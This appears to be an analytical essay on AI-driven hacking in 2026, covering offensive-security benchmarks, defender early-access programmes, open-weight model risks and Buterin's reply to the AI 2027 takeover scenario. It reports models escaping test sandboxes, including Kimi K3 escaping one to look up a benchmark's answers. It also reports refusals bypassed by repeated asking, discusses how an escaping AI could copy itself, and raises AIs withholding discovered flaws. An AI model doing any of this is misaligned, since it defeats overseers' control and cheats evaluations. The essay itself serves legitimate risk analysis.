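Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, describes another quick change in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Closed models started solving parts of it in early 2026, and K3 did so by the summer. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly more reliable than K3 over a long operation.

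The closed models kept improving too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model, which OpenAI launched in November, broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match this result between about March and June 2027.

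AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for the test, which the public can't do. Because Astra is a closed model, its developer can also watch for misuse and ban users. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

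### Letting defenders go first

Project Glasswing was meant to use Anthropic's lead to give defenders a head start. McCann (2026), in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, says its members included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

The best argument for this policy is Firefox. Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws, so anyone who later got a model as good as Mythos Preview would not find them in an up-to-date copy.

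Most software makers were not selected for the programme. Hundreds of open-source projects received reports from Anthropic, but a report is less useful than the model. With the model, Mozilla could decide what to search, repeat the search and check its own patches, while a volunteer might receive a long report about one flaw and have no way to look for others like it. The maker of a program like Packhorse might get neither the model nor a report. A company outside the programme also can't use the model to search the software it wrote for its own offices, which nobody else is likely to examine.

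Early access also does little for owners who are slow to patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on these "trailing-edge" organisations and argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has partly protected them, a limit AI could remove. Most stages of an attack used to need a skilled person, so a small hospital may have been safe mainly because nobody with the necessary skill had time to attack it.

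A second objection is that restricting one model doesn't keep its abilities from the public for long. Anthropic can withhold its own model, but it can't stop other companies from building a similar one. By July 2026, CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones, which only a restricted model had done in April. Defenders outside the programme could use those models too.

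Moonshot tried a different kind of restriction by removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's exploit test, compared with 81% for the released version. The removal reduced the model's successes by about a tenth, while the improvement since K3 had more than doubled them. An attacker could also download the model and train it on the missing material.

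Even a lasting lead may not protect defenders if attacking is much easier than defending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes this point about AI in general, and adds that the balance between attack and defence may matter most when models approach a limit on performance. For software, that limit would be a model that finds every flaw. Once attackers also have such a model, defenders can't gain an advantage from a better one, and security depends on who has patched.

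Giving defenders access first seems worthwhile for products whose makers can fix hundreds of flaws in a few months. With the same notice, other makers mostly end up with a longer list of unfixed flaws.

### Why people who work on this disagree

Mozilla gives the most hopeful account, writing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Until 2026, it says, makers of well-defended software didn't expect to eliminate exploits, so they tried to make each one so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford it, and those attackers would not waste it on an ordinary target. Mozilla thinks cheap discovery removes the attacker's long-term advantage, because a defender no longer needs months of an expert's time to find the same flaw.

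Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets this condition, but a lot of software does not. Android phones that waited most of a year for the SQLite fix did not meet it, and the orphaned storage boxes never can.

Stenberg, who works on a small project, expected attackers to gain first. In April 2026 he wrote that it was "probably a good time for the bad guys", who could use the same tools to find many flaws before projects had the time and people to fix them. He expected it to take even longer for everyone to install the new versions. The figures since then mostly support him on the delay, but they don't show how much attackers have gained from it.

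When Google announced the criminals' AI-built zero-day in May, the company's John Hultquist said the race to find flaws with AI had "already begun," according to Axios. The agents that Amazon caught in September are stronger evidence than the May case that attackers have started, because Amazon could read the logs of the search itself.

Garrity replies that a race can begin without changing much. He calls the effect so far "real but modest" and thinks giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He based this view on attacks up to June 2026, before Google's count rose in August and before anyone could download K3.1 Pro. He also said exploitation might increase as the best models became more widely available, so the months after November 2026 are a better test of his view than the months before.

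These sources disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mozilla describes where a well-staffed project can end up, Stenberg describes the wait before other projects get there, and Garrity describes the attacks that people had noticed by the middle of the year. Garrity and Hultquist do disagree about how many AI-found zero-days attackers are using unnoticed, and the public counts can't settle that.

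### Damage that outlasts the flaw

Even a short head start is enough to do harm that a patch can't undo. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, used four Windows zero-days. Microsoft patched them, but the patches did not repair the centrifuges the attack had destroyed.

Stolen data is also hard to take back. In 2015 the US government's personnel office said intruders had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change their fingerprints as they would a password. Some stolen secrets, such as a company's unpublished earnings, lose their value within weeks, but the names of informants or the design of a weapon can stay valuable for decades.

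A destructive attack may do enormous harm and still be reversible. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world within a day, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about three months earlier. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which its chairman later said took ten days. A country that lost its electricity, hospitals and telephones at the same time would find it much harder to recover, because the people repairing each system would depend on the others.

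Using many flaws at once is more worrying than using them one at a time. An attacker who uses one flaw a month gives defenders 11 months to improve between the first attack and the twelfth, but one who saves up 12 flaws and uses them all on the same day gives defenders no such time. The flaws only have to stay unpatched until that day, so the attack still works if someone else finds them afterwards.

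However, an attack that must succeed everywhere is difficult. If an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each of ten separately built systems, the chance of disabling all ten is only 35%. With a 99% chance for each, it rises to 90%. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, a single exploit might disable them all. Variety in software therefore protects a country against this kind of attack, even if the individual products are no more secure.

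An AI system trying to escape its developer's control could also use a brief opening to copy itself elsewhere, and patching the flaw would not delete the copy. But the copy would need enough hardware to run on, and the largest models need a lot. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 3 terabytes at one byte each. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in about seven hours, but just holding the model in memory would take about 38 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each.

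So a large model can't simply hide on home computers. It would need to steal, rent or be given space in a data centre, where whoever pays for the electricity may notice dozens of busy chips. Smaller models and better compression would make hiding easier. A copy that earned money and paid its own bills might attract little attention.

In 2026, AI models escaped their test environments and got into systems they were not supposed to reach. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the most serious case the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. By July, a model had found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broken into another organisation's working network. In August, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

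Both cases show that a model can gain outside access without a person directing each step. K3 apparently gained access only to get the answers, which it could do in one visit. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, describes the Hugging Face intrusion as a complete attack but doesn't mention the model keeping its access or copying itself. So neither case is evidence that an AI system can stay in an outside network after people start looking for it.

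### AI 2027 and Buterin's reply

The best-known story of an AI takeover is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, then hunts down the survivors with drones. Hacking matters here because it affects whether people could defend themselves.

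Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders might keep up with the leading AI. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives that AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

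Those defences work only if Consensus-1 can't hack them all and switch them off. Buterin thinks it couldn't, because he expects security to strongly favour defenders in the end. If good bug-finding tools are openly available, developers will run them automatically on every change and remove the flaws before release. He expects some flaws to remain in programs whose intended behaviour is hard to specify and in software that nobody considers critical. He doesn't think either exception covers the systems that keep people alive.

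Some of this has started to happen. Mozilla planned to scan every change to Firefox before release, much as Buterin describes. But it was still fixing more than 200 flaws a month in the autumn of 2026, and the water utilities that Volt Typhoon entered are critical systems with very few security staff. Some of Buterin's evidence is also weak. He extrapolates a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey that was compiled by an AI research tool and assumes top-quality security techniques.

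Buterin would answer that today's water utilities are the wrong comparison because the scenario in *AI 2027* includes superintelligence. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes. This is a good argument against the idea that AI would greatly help attackers but not defenders. However, it doesn't show that people would install the secure code in time. Buterin also accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws in the short term.

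Buterin's defence also doesn't have to be perfect. An AI that already has a powerful position would risk losing it if an attack partly failed, so a high chance of partial failure might deter it. The calculation with ten separate systems supports him here, provided that the systems really are separate. He also requires this separation, with local authorities running their own security and Consensus-1 having no control over them.

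*Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes that condition. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and people would depend on those AIs to build their defences, so the AIs could fail to produce any defence that would get in their way. The reply also argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any people can think of, so rebutting one particular plan proves little.

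The point about the coalition is the stronger of the two, and it applies to bug-finding in particular. When a model reports a flaw, a programmer can run the program and see it crash. If the model finds 100 flaws and reports 97, no such test reveals the other three. Searching with several models from different AI developers would help, unless the models cooperate. A mathematical proof of correctness would help more, because programmers can check it without trusting the AI that wrote it.

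Much also depends on how far ahead the leading AI is. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratio between first and second place stays the same. If the growth rate itself rises, the leader pulls further ahead. In the worst case, the leader makes one sudden discovery and uses it to make all the others first.

A steady gap in months may not be reassuring, because the same gap means a larger difference in ability when models improve faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model with a five-month lead can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which raises that factor to 2.1. If the doubling time fell to one month, the factor would be 32.

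This is why Buterin worries about plans to keep the best AI in the hands of one trusted developer. He supports slowing the development of superintelligence, but thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. Open-weight models narrow that lead but also give criminals tools that nobody can recall. Criminals were the more immediate problem in 2026, because several laboratories had models of similar strength and many system owners had not installed the previous month's patches.
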